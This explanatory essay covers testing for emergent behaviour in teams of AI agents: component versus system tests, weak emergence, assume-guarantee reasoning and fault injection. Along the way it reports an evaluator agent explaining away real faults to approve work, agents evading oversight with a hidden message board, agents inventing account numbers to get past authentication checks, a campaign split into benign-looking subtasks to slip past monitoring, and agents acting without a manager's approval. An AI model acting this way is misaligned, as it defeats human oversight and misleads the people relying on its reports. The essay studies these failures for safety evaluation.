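# Evaluating emergent behaviour in systems of interacting AI agents

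## What a composed AI system is and what counts as emergent

A composed AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose outputs, messages or shared resources affect one another. Companies use such systems mainly to write software, and social scientists use them to simulate towns and social networks. Some agents already deal with strangers' agents on the open internet. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers nevertheless build and test AI systems in isolation. A group of agents that all pass their own tests can still do something that none of those tests showed. Such behaviour is usually called "emergent", a word with a long history in philosophy and several meanings that have little to do with testing.

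### Agents and the links between them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, for example by running a command or editing a file, and observes the outcome. A verb like "plan" describes only the model's output, which would count as planning if a person had produced it, and not what goes on inside the model.

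The software that runs the loop is the harness. It assembles the model's input, turns the output into actions, feeds the results back, and may hold an action until a person approves it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, "scaffold", for added tools and memory modules, but "harness" can cover both for most purposes. The same model in two harnesses makes two different agents, so a good test score for one is weak evidence about the other. Starting one specification twice also makes two agents, each with its own context, which is the text the model has to work from at a given moment.

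A team of three AI agents might build a web page where members of a tennis club can book a court. The planner turns the club's request into a specification, the coder writes the program, and the tester tries it out and either passes it or rejects it with a list of faults. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a real team of this kind. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. One agent would write a file, and another would read it and reply in the same file or a new one.

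Reid and colleagues use "link" to mean any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a folder both can write to. The simplest arrangement of links is a pipeline, in which the planner hands over to the coder and the coder to the tester, and nothing flows back. Some customer-service systems work roughly like this. A router passes each query, with its whole original context, to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

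In an orchestrator-subagent system, one agent directs the others. The planner might start four coders in parallel, give each a part of the booking page, and put the pieces together. The coders then learn about each other's work only through what the planner forwards. Commercial coding tools already start worker agents this way. In a peer system, no agent is in charge. The agents post to a shared message board or edit the same codebase, and the coder can break the tester's checks by renaming a function, even if neither has messaged the other. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts such designs into centralised, decentralised and hybrid ones.

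The loosest arrangement is a market in which agents from different companies trade with each other. If the coder buys a payment module from another company's agent, no single party can read the prompts on both sides, and the club's developer cannot test the seller's agent beforehand or count on it staying the same.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding. Unplanned contact was more common, since two employees' assistants can interact through a shared calendar or document that nobody thought of as connecting them.

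### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A component test evaluates one agent, with fixed material replacing the rest of the team. For the planner, an examiner supplies a few hundred requests and scores the resulting specifications for completeness. The coder gets specifications written by hand, and its score is the share of its programs that pass hidden checks. The tester gets a mixture of sound programs and programs with planted faults, and its two scores are the share of faults it catches and the share of sound programs it wrongly rejects.

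A system-level test gives the club's request to the assembled team and scores the result, for example by checking whether the page lets a member book a court and stops two members from booking the same one. The examiner can also score parts of the process that belong to no single agent, such as the number of rounds before coder and tester agree, or whether a fault the tester reported is still there at the end. Such a test covers only one configuration, meaning one choice of models, prompts, roles, tools and links. Each execution from start to finish is one run.

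A property of a composed system is emergent relative to a stated set of component tests if it appears in runs of the system but is neither shown by the results of those tests nor derivable from them by a rule fixed in advance. Without the condition about derivation, a team's total bill would count as emergent, because no single agent's test contains it, even though anyone can calculate it by adding up the agents' individual bills.

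As a hypothetical example, suppose the team is a pipeline in which each run ends when the tester passes or rejects the page. When tested separately, the coder writes a faulty program 20% of the time and the tester catches 90% of faults. If these rates carry over to the team, a faulty page should get through in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of runs. If the team instead lets one through in 10% of runs, the extra eight percentage points are emergent relative to the two separate tests and the rule of multiplying the fault and miss rates.

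Suppose someone then reads the files and finds that the cause is a note in which the coder claims to have checked everything, which leads the tester to check less carefully. The examiner adds a component test that gives the tester the program with such a note, and the catch rate falls to 50%. The prediction becomes 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, which matches the team's observed rate, so the result is no longer emergent relative to the enlarged set of tests.

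A bad result from the team therefore doesn't prove emergence. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator would find real faults, then produce reasons why they were minor and approve the work. The engineer discovered this while running the whole system, but testing the evaluator alone on work with planted faults could have caught it. The repair was also limited to the evaluator, whose instructions were rewritten over several rounds.

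Other definitions are stricter. The survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the emergence of collective intelligence as the appearance of "qualitatively new abilities that no single agent can achieve". This excludes failures, since they are not abilities. It is also hard to show that no single agent can do a task, because one agent with more time or a better prompt might manage it. The relative definition requires only a list of the tests and their results.

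Research on language models also uses "emergent" in a different sense, where "emergent abilities" are those that larger models have and small ones lack, such as multi-digit arithmetic. The comparison is between models of different sizes, each working alone. Emergence in a composed system depends on how the agents behave together compared with how they behave apart, and the models themselves can stay the same. A larger coder may well gain an ability that is emergent in the language-model sense, and a component test of the coder will then show it.

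### Weak and strong emergence

In philosophy, the term "emergent" covers things like tornadoes, ant colonies and minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, an emergent thing is generally one that depends on its components but is also in some way autonomous, with features and regularities of its own. Philosophers disagree about how autonomous it is.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the modest definition of emergence that comes closest to engineering. It considers a system of small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule (the "microdynamic"), given external conditions that include the starting state and any later disturbance. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step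 by step.

His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, sends smaller patterns gliding away across the grid. Although the rule is simple and involves no chance, the only known way to find out whether the pattern will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

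The definition applies fairly well to the software team. The parts are the agents with their contexts and files, and the models and harnesses together make up the rule. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Bedau treats every accidental effect in a system as an external condition, so a single run of the team is a simulation under one particular sequence of accidents. Bedau shows that one can still estimate the probability that a grid soon produces a glider by observing many random grids, and he treats that probability as a modest general law about grids. The rate at which the team ships faulty pages can be estimated from many runs in the same way.

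Weak emergence and emergence relative to component tests are still different properties, and neither implies the other. The eight-point excess in the example was emergent relative to the original component tests, but it was not weakly emergent, because it could be calculated from one new test and a multiplication without simulating the team. Conversely, the coder's behaviour on a long task can presumably be derived from the arithmetic inside its model only by running that arithmetic. That would make the behaviour weakly emergent if the parts are taken to be the arithmetic operations, but a component test that treats the whole coder as one part still shows it.

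Bedau's definition also covers many uninteresting properties, such as the exact order of every keystroke in a run, which may be obtainable only by running the team. Bedau accepts this. He considers weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception", so the task is to pick out the interesting cases. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would instead tighten the definition by requiring that the large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full list of details captures them. "The tester approves whatever carries a confident note" would meet that condition, but the list of keystrokes probably would not.

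In the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version of strong emergence, which Bedau discusses, the whole acts directly on its parts with a causal power that does not come from the parts and their arrangement. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that there is no clear empirical evidence for such powers, and notes that there are replies, mostly about consciousness. An engineer does not need to settle the dispute. In the software team, every message comes from a model call and every file change from a tool, and a fault that appears only in the assembled team is just as serious if ordinary causes fully explain it.

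If ordinary causes account for everything, then "emergent" seems to mean only "not yet understood", and the word will apply to less and less as knowledge grows. Hempel and Oppenheim made the best-known form of this objection, and *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments* (1948) draws the right conclusion from it, that emergence, like predictability, is relative to a body of information. A lunar eclipse can be predicted from the laws of motion and optics together with the positions and speeds of the bodies involved, but not from the laws alone. A claim that an event is emergent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the information it is relative to.

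This rules out vague claims of emergent behaviour that name no tests, but it doesn't affect the relative definition, which names them. In the example, the cause of the extra failures is fully known by the end, but it remains true that the first two tests did not show them. Anyone who approved the team because of those two tests made a mistake, and learning the cause later does not change that. The order of discovery also matters, because the examiner thought of the test with the note only after watching the team.

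Bedau also replies that, for some properties, better understanding would not remove the need to run the system. A being with unlimited calculating speed would finish the simulation faster than people do, but she would still have to run it. The evidence for this is weaker than his confidence suggests. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Game of Life pattern ever settles down. But for particular patterns, including the R pentomino, Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and he relies on nobody having found one. The same is true of teams of language-model agents, which have been studied far less.

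### Division of labour and collusion

Emergent properties need not be bad under this definition. Project Sid, a simulation that van Duijn and colleagues describe, put up to 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft without scripting their interactions, and they came to specialise as farmers, miners and guards. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the agents may have retrieved this pattern from the models' training text, which is full of villages with farmers and guards, instead of developing it together. Under the relative definition, we can check for emergence by placing each agent alone in the same world and seeing which trade it takes up. The mixture of trades is emergent if nearly all the agents farm when alone but divide the work when together, and it is not emergent if they choose the same mixture in both cases.

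Experiments on naming conventions come closer to passing such a check. Agents interact in pairs and try to agree on a name for something, with no central coordination. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports populations of 24 to 200 agents. Conventions spread through the whole population, and strong collective biases appeared even when individual agents seemed to have none.

The same system can produce both useful and harmful behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues report that agents in AgentVerse, where the designers assigned roles, volunteered help to one another, gave way to their peers' criticism, and occasionally acted destructively, none of which the designers had planned.

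Collusion is the clearest case of a harmful group property, because the behaviour itself is just cooperation. Hammond and colleagues use the word for cooperation in competitive settings where people do not want it, such as a market where rival sellers should be undercutting one another. The software team is a small example of such a setting, since the tester's role is to oppose the coder. In Anthropic's system, the generator and the evaluator negotiated a written contract before each stage of the work, setting out what would count as done. Two agents could agree in this way on checks that a half-finished booking page would pass. The coder would then meet the contract and the tester would apply it accurately, so a component test that supplied the contract ready-made would find no fault in either. Anthropic's contracts were detailed, with 27 criteria for one stage, but finding that out required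 having the two agents negotiate.

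## Why some behaviour appears only when the agents run together

Engineers of conventional hardware and software can use assume-guarantee reasoning to examine the parts of a system one at a time and still reach a valid conclusion about the whole. AI agents that write to each other in ordinary language break several of the method's conditions, so testing each agent separately is not enough to evaluate a team.

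### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Few components behave well in every environment. The tester in the booking-page team, for example, cannot find faults in an empty folder, even when it works correctly. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli addressed this by giving each component an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its own behaviour as long as the assumption holds.

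Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, set out the simplest version. They write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. To show that M₁ and M₂ have P when they run together, an engineer establishes two claims:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ secures P in any system where A holds.
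- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ secures A in any system at all.

M₂ guarantees A everywhere, so A holds in the system made of M₁ and M₂. M₁ guarantees P wherever A holds, so P holds in that system too. The engineer never has to examine the pair, which saves a lot of work because two components with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states.

In the booking-page team, let M₁ be the tester and M₂ the coder. P is the property that no faulty page passes, and A is the assumption that the coder hands over its program without any claims about its quality. The examiner measured the tester's 90% catch rate on material that satisfied A, although nobody had written A down. The coder's confident notes then violated it. Both component tests were accurate, but nobody had established that the coder satisfies A. (Strictly, the rule covers only properties that hold in every execution. A tester that misses one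 fault in ten doesn't secure P even when A holds, and language models rarely offer more than such rates.)

The rule is hard to apply even to conventional programs. A must be strong enough for M₁ to deliver P, yet much simpler than M₂, or using it saves little over examining the whole system. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu consider it hard to find such assumptions by hand, and they use a learning algorithm that proposes an assumption and corrects it whenever a check produces a counterexample. The simple rule also doesn't support circular reasoning. That rarely matters in a pipeline, but once the tester sends fault reports back, the coder works well only if the reports are sound, and the tester works well only if the coder's notes are honest. Neither agent then does what the other needs "in any system at all", so the rule can't be applied.

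### Why free text resists stated assumptions

The learning algorithm treats a component as a machine with a finite list of observable actions, such as sending a message or calling a function. The list can include "the coder hands over a program", but not everything the accompanying note might contain. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang and Qu, 2026) describes systems in which agents negotiate their interfaces in natural language while they run, whereas older software uses fixed function signatures. A compiler can reject a call whose inputs don't match the signature in number or type, but it can't reject a note for being overconfident.

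To state A properly, an engineer would have to describe every message that makes the tester less careful. "I have checked everything" is one, and others might be a long list of passed checks or a remark that the club's chair has already approved the page. The set of such messages is open-ended and changes with the tester's model. A stricter format helps only a little. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, a conceptual paper without experiments, that agents also exchange structured data without any guarantee about its meaning. A field named "tested" can hold the valid value "true" whether or not the coder tested anything.

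Language models can translate requirements into formal logic, but the translations are unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Models got the syntax of temporal logic, another formal language, right more than 90% of the time, so a wrong formula can easily look fine. The figures for meaning come from a single benchmark, and current models may well do better. But even a perfect translator would need the full requirement, which nobody knows for the tester.

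Contracts work better on actions that are already structured. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies them to the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A program can check this guarantee because both the refund and the limit are numbers. However, the check happens during the run and covers only the sequence of calls that actually occurs. Some guarantees also can't be definitely violated while the run continues. For example, if the agent must eventually answer every request, a missing answer could still come.

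### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Agents can also fail together when neither misleads the other. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using a model made of capabilities and rules. A capability is something a system can do, such as querying a database. Under a rule, a system with all the capabilities in one set also gains those in another. The closure of a set of capabilities is the set reached by starting with them and applying the rules until nothing new is added. In Spera's travel example, a system starts with two capabilities, reading a request and retrieving the user's profile. After five rounds of applying the rules, it has twelve, including a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance together.

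A set of capabilities is safe if nothing in it, and nothing that can be derived from it, is forbidden. Suppose there are three capabilities, a, b and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that a and b together yield f. If one agent has only a and another has only b, each agent's capabilities are safe, but their combined capabilities are unsafe because they yield f.

1. An agent with only a lacks b, so the rule never applies. Its closure is {a}, which is safe.
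2. An agent with only b lacks a. Its closure is {b}, which is also safe.
3. The pair has {a, b}, so the rule applies. The closure is {a, b, f}, which is unsafe.

In the booking-page team, a might be reading the members' phone numbers, b publishing a web page, and f publishing the phone numbers. The failure depends on a rule that needs two inputs, here a and b. If every rule needed only one, any capability the pair could reach would follow step by step from a capability one agent already had, and that agent could have reached it alone.

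Spera concedes that the mathematical point is old. Logicians knew it from work on logic programming in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. Spera claims novelty for the application to AI agents and the algorithms that come with it. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so the author has a commercial interest in the conclusion that checking components is not enough. Anyone can check the three-line proof of that conclusion, but the commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the other results. One of them appears to be wrong. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe combination is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable for large systems as far as anyone knows. But Spera's own algorithm decides this quickly by computing the closure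 of the set, then the closure with each capability removed in turn.

The theorem also shows less about emergence than its title suggests. An examiner who knows the rules can pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure in time proportional to the size of the rule list, without running any agents. The examiner can then derive the forbidden result from the component tests, so it is not emergent relative to them. The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the rules for what two language-model agents can do with each other's outputs.

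Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 benchmark trajectories, which are step-by-step records of tool use, and found at least one in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in one dataset and 36.5% in the other. These dependencies are between tools, and most are presumably harmless, such as a price comparison that needs both flight and hotel results. Spera did not count unsafe outcomes or pairs of agents. In one dataset, an automatic rule identified the dependencies and people checked a tenth of the cases. A planned replication on two further datasets was still pending. The theorem's condition therefore seems common in tool use, but how often it leads to harm is unknown.

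*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that had Claude split an espionage campaign into benign-looking subtasks, which the group then gave to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign because the harm lay in the combination of subtasks.

### Corrigible agents that bypass a human together

Incentives can change what a group of agents does even if its capabilities stay the same. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies corrigibility, which means that an agent allows people to correct it or switch it off. In the paper's model, an agent is unsure how much its action is worth and can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Waiting lets the human, who knows the true value, stop a harmful action, but the human sometimes decides wrongly. Under the paper's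 standard settings, for instance, the human approves an action worth 1 unit only 73% of the time. An agent counts as corrigible if its expected payoff from waiting is at least as high as from acting or switching off. If its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with variance 1, the agent is corrigible exactly when the mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one human manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and the payoff is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each cell of the table gives the payoff agent 1 expects, then the payoff agent 2 expects.

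| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

A component test corresponds to running each agent with the other off. Both agents pass, since each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. When both are present and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. After that, neither gains by changing its choice, and no other combination of fixed choices is stable in this way. Both campaigns launch without the manager's approval, although by their own estimates both agents would have done better if both had waited. Waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent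 expects to lose money, and acting first prevents this.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible individually are corrigible as a group, whatever their beliefs. In that case, testing each agent separately would be enough. But the result fails under small departures from additivity. For example, if acting together adds a constant bonus of 0.15, an agent whose own action has an expected value of 0.4 has an effective value of 0.55 when the other agent acts. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent stops waiting.

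This work involved no language models. The agents in the model calculate expected payoffs exactly, choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, and the example is close to the boundary, with 0.49 against 0.48. Anderson cites the result to support the claim that safety is often non-compositional, but it can show only that corrigibility sometimes fails to carry over, not how often this happens with real agents.

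### Multiplying success rates

If a pipeline has five independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the pipeline succeeds in 0.95⁵ = 77% of runs. With twenty such steps, it succeeds in 36%. Like the agents' total bill, this decline is not emergent, because it can be calculated from the individual parts. But a real pipeline's success rate can be higher or lower than the calculated one.

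Checking each step and retrying failures raises a pipeline's success rate. Suppose each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, on the first try or on a retry, and a checker catches 90% of failures, never rejects good work, and triggers one retry. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993, and the pipeline succeeds in about 96% of runs. Real checkers are less reliable. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that about 75% of failures raised no error and produced a plausible but unusable answer. In one system, the agent that revised the plan kept rejecting a correct answer that another agent had found, until time ran out.

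When agents share errors, their failures are not independent, and the effect depends on whether every agent must succeed or one is enough. If all five steps of a pipeline fail on the same 5% of requests, the pipeline succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 77% if the failures were independent. But shared errors make redundant checks less effective. Two testers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. Bisconti and colleagues warn that an AI supervisor can make the same errors as the agents it monitors, because it is the same kind of model. Anderson adds that agents working in the same codebase can all go wrong at once if something in it misleads them, and recommends using monitors from a different model family.

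Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the pipeline's success rate only if each rate is measured on the inputs that earlier steps actually produce when they succeed. A component test on handwritten specifications measures a different rate. For example, if the first of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, and the other four succeed 95% of the time on handwritten inputs but 90% on the real output of their predecessors, the pipeline succeeds in 0.95 × 0.90⁴ = 62% of runs. This can happen even though every step passed its component test and no individual output looks wrong.

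One error can also cause others. If each of twenty independent steps has a 5% chance of error, the expected number of wrong steps is one. If the first error makes every later step wrong as well, the expected number is nearly eight. Dantas and colleagues cite a general bound from research on imitation learning, in which mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. They suggest that an agent's errors may compound in this way after a monitor blocks it, but none of the studies they reviewed tests this.

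### What happens only during a run

In an agent team, the text a model produces may decide which agent works next, which tool it calls and whether a step needs repeating, whereas in an ordinary program a reader can find the conditions for each branch in the code before it runs. The planner might start two coders for one request and four for a slightly different one. Ma and colleagues note that even a retry changes the structure of the run. Testing the coder alone cannot show how often the planner will call it, or with which half-finished files.

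Chance affects a run because models choose words partly at random and tools such as web search return different results from one day to the next. Timing also matters, because agents work in parallel. Spera compared planning programs that decide when a step may begin, including one that tracks only dependencies between pairs of capabilities. On recorded runs whose branches finished more than 50 milliseconds apart, that program began a step before all the inputs were ready in 21.4% of the cases with a joint dependency. This fault never appeared in synthetic tests, because their parallel branches finished at the same time.

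*MAESTRO* contains some of the few measurements of how much whole runs vary. Ma and colleagues ran twelve example systems at least twenty times each. The systems had three to six agents each and came mostly from the official collections of agent frameworks. Pairs of runs were compared using two measures. The first, Jaccard similarity, is the number of links that occur in both runs divided by the number that occur in at least one. The second is the length of the longest sequence of calls that appears in the same order in both runs, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer run.

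Suppose that in one run the planner calls the coder, the coder calls the tester, and the page passes. Another run starts the same way, but the tester sends the page back once and the coder resubmits it. Two of the three distinct links occur in both runs, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The shared sequence has two calls and the longer run has four, so the order similarity is 0.5.

Across the twelve systems, Jaccard similarity averaged 0.86 and order similarity 0.65. Mostly the same agents talked to each other each time, but the order changed. The exception was a travel planner that scored 1.0 on both measures because its agents spoke in a fixed rotation.

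Order similarity between models depended heavily on the system's design. When Ma and colleagues swapped the underlying model in three general-purpose designs, it averaged 0.97 for CRAG, which looks up documents and corrects poor results; 0.54 for a design that searches a tree of possible solutions; and 0.47 for one that writes a plan and keeps revising it. The CRAG figure is hard to reconcile with the wider comparison, where CRAG was among the systems with low order similarity. The figure is an average of medians, which may hide untypical runs.

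These numbers probably understate the variation that matters. A system with three agents has only a few possible links, which by itself raises the overlap. Neither measure covers the content of the messages, and two runs with identical calls can produce a sound page in one case and a faulty page in the other. The models were also small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the exact values may not apply to current systems.

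Memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its past. Zhang and Qu even define a running agent as its whole history of inputs, goals and outputs. In the systems they describe, much of an agent's behaviour comes from files of instructions, skills and notes, which the agents can rewrite as they work. A component test usually starts with a clean memory. After forty booking pages, the tester's notes may include a remark that this coder rarely makes mistakes, and a tester that reads this remark differs somewhat from the one the examiner approved.

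Each output also becomes another agent's input, so small changes of meaning can accumulate. The planner writes that "members" can book a court, the coder takes this to mean registered users, and the tester checks that anyone with a login can book. Each reading is defensible, but former members who still have logins can now book courts. Bisconti and colleagues call this semantic drift. They also describe models following instructions in another model's output because they treat them as authoritative. Cheating can spread between agents in the same way.

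Agents also affect each other through shared resources that nobody thinks of as messages. If two coding agents run their checks on the same machine, each slows the other down. If both treat a slow check as a failed one and restart it, the machine gets slower still, and with enough agents the job queue becomes overloaded. The same retry rule may work well when an agent has the machine to itself. Shared resources can also become communication channels that a diagram of the intended links would not show. Anderson recounts that OpenAI agents, during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, used filenames in an internal package manager as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

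### What analysis can settle before a run

Anyone who knows the joint rules or the payoffs can predict the published phone numbers and the unapproved campaigns without running the agents. Dantas and colleagues describe a program that finds structural defects in a fixed workflow in less than a second, even when the graph has thousands of nodes. But the program needs the finished graph, so it can't check in advance a plan that a model writes during the run in response to what it observes.

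Running the agents together supplies the facts that such calculations lack: how often the tester catches faults in pages this coder actually wrote, which notes accompany those pages, and which paths the planner chooses. An examiner can add component tests for causes that a run has revealed, such as the confident note, but not for causes nobody has seen yet. There are also far more possible configurations than anyone can run.

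Designers can change how much behaviour appears only when the agents run together. A fixed speaking order makes the sequence of calls predictable, and structured refund requests can be checked against a contract. Both make the system less flexible, and a fixed order still doesn't determine the content of the messages.

Another option is to let the agents run freely and have a monitor check each action just before it happens. The monitor cannot check actions the agents have not yet generated, and a series of individually safe actions can still leave the task unsafe or unfinished. In one experiment that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the legitimate route, the agents invented account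 numbers to get past the authentication checks, and when it blocked those, they invented more. Dantas and colleagues give these figures their lowest certainty rating because they come from a single study of two open-weight models that nobody has replicated.

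## Building a test of the whole system

To test the booking-page team as a whole, an examiner has to assemble it somewhere, give it work, and decide beforehand what would count as a failure. Each of these choices limits what the result can show.

### What to assemble and what to count

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute list four parts that a simulated multi-agent system has to include. These are the agents, with their models, prompts, tools and memory; the infrastructure that connects them, such as message channels and shared databases; the controls, such as permissions and monitors; and the environment, meaning everything the agents can observe or change. A test covers only one configuration, so the examiner has to use the same models, prompts and tools as the deployed system. Reid and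 colleagues also suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

The system's boundary is not obvious, because the coder may download packages from a public registry or buy a payment module from a stranger's agent. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list drawing this boundary as an open problem, partly because agents and the links between them can change during deployment. A workable rule is to include everything the team can change and everything that can change the team, use a stand-in for anything that can't be included, and record each stand-in as an assumption of the test.

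The test also has to last long enough for memory to build up. The team may finish one booking page in an hour, but if the tester grows less careful by the fortieth page, the examiner will see this only by running forty jobs without clearing the memory. Long tests cost more and leave less money for repetitions.

Failure is best defined as a state of the world that a program can check, such as two bookings for the same court at the same hour, because the agents' own reports of success are weak evidence. The definition should also cover damage outside the task, such as deleted files or money spent, because a team of agents can complete the task and still do harm.

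### Simulation with invented counterparts

A simulation puts the real agents in an environment written by the examiner. For the booking-page team, the examiner would supply a club's request, a fake payment service, and a stand-in for the club secretary to answer the planner's questions. The stand-in can be a script with fixed replies or another language model instructed to play a busy secretary. The examiner runs the team many times from the same starting point and changes one thing between batches, such as the number of coders or whether the secretary contradicts herself. This produces a failure rate and a set of transcripts for each variant.

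Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for multi-agent systems, since nobody can explore by hand every history a group of agents might produce. Simulations typically miss problems that real counterparts would cause, because the simulated ones are invented. A scripted secretary never asks for anything its author did not think of, and a language model in the role may well be clearer and more patient than a real secretary. Other simplifications hide other faults. If the coder has five tools in the simulation and fifty in deployment, the test cannot show whether it picks the right one out of fifty. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because it can make the simulation more like tennis clubs in general without making it more like this club.

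To compensate, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the examiner has moderate doubts about the simulation, a factor of 3 gives an estimate of 6%. The factor is an unmeasured judgment of how far to trust the simulation. It also can't correct for the worst case, a failure that the simulation cannot produce, because the simulated rate is then zero and multiplying it by any factor leaves it unchanged.

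### A sandbox copy of the deployment

A sandbox is a copy of the real deployment, cut off from the outside. The examiner copies the harnesses, prompts, permissions, codebase and data, and collects real past requests. The examiner then replays the requests, lets the team of agents finish each job, inspects the resulting page and database, and restores the copy before the next job, unless the aim is to study memory. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and a narrow set of permitted actions, and expanding both as trust in the controls grows.

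A sandbox's outputs are more concrete than a simulation's: a finished page that members could use, the changes the agents made to the database, and the bill. A sandbox can also expose infrastructure faults that a simulation with fake services would probably miss, such as a permission that is too broad or two agents slowing each other down on the same machine.

The test misses whatever the isolation removed. A real secretary can change her mind after seeing the first version of the page, but replayed requests are fixed in advance. The payment seller's agent belongs to another company, so the examiner has to use a stand-in for it even in a test of the whole system. Since the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, a test of even a perfect copy will reach only a few of them.

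### Fault injection, worked through on the booking-page team

Ordinary runs may take a long time to produce a rare fault, so the examiner can cause one deliberately. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults wherever work or information passes between parts of the system: at handoffs, in memory, in tools and in outside services. The faults can be delayed replies, garbled messages, contradictory tool results or an agent that doesn't answer. The examiner then checks whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or amplifies it.

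Suppose the planner's specification includes the line "two members cannot book the same court at the same time". The examiner puts a small program between planner and coder that deletes this line and leaves the rest of the message intact. The tester still receives the full specification. The examiner carries out 100 runs with the deletion and 100 without it, using the same requests, and tries to double-book a court on every finished page. In this invented example, the runs with the deletion end as follows:

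| What happened to the missing rule | Runs |
|---|---|
| The coder adds the rule unprompted | 60 |
| The tester rejects the page and the coder repairs it | 20 |
| The tester rejects the page, then passes a repair that doesn't work | 4 |
| The tester passes the page the first time | 16 |

The team contains the fault in 60 runs and recovers in 20. In the other 20, the finished page allows double bookings. If 4 of the 100 undisturbed runs also end that way, the deletion raises the rate of this outcome by 16 percentage points. The undisturbed runs are necessary because the team sometimes fails to apply the rule even when it hasn't been deleted.

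To look for amplification, the examiner keeps the memory and gives the team a request from a second club. In a few of the bad runs, the coder may have noted that "simultaneous bookings are allowed", and the planner may copy this into the new specification. If so, one deleted line has damaged two pages, and it will keep damaging new ones until someone corrects the note.

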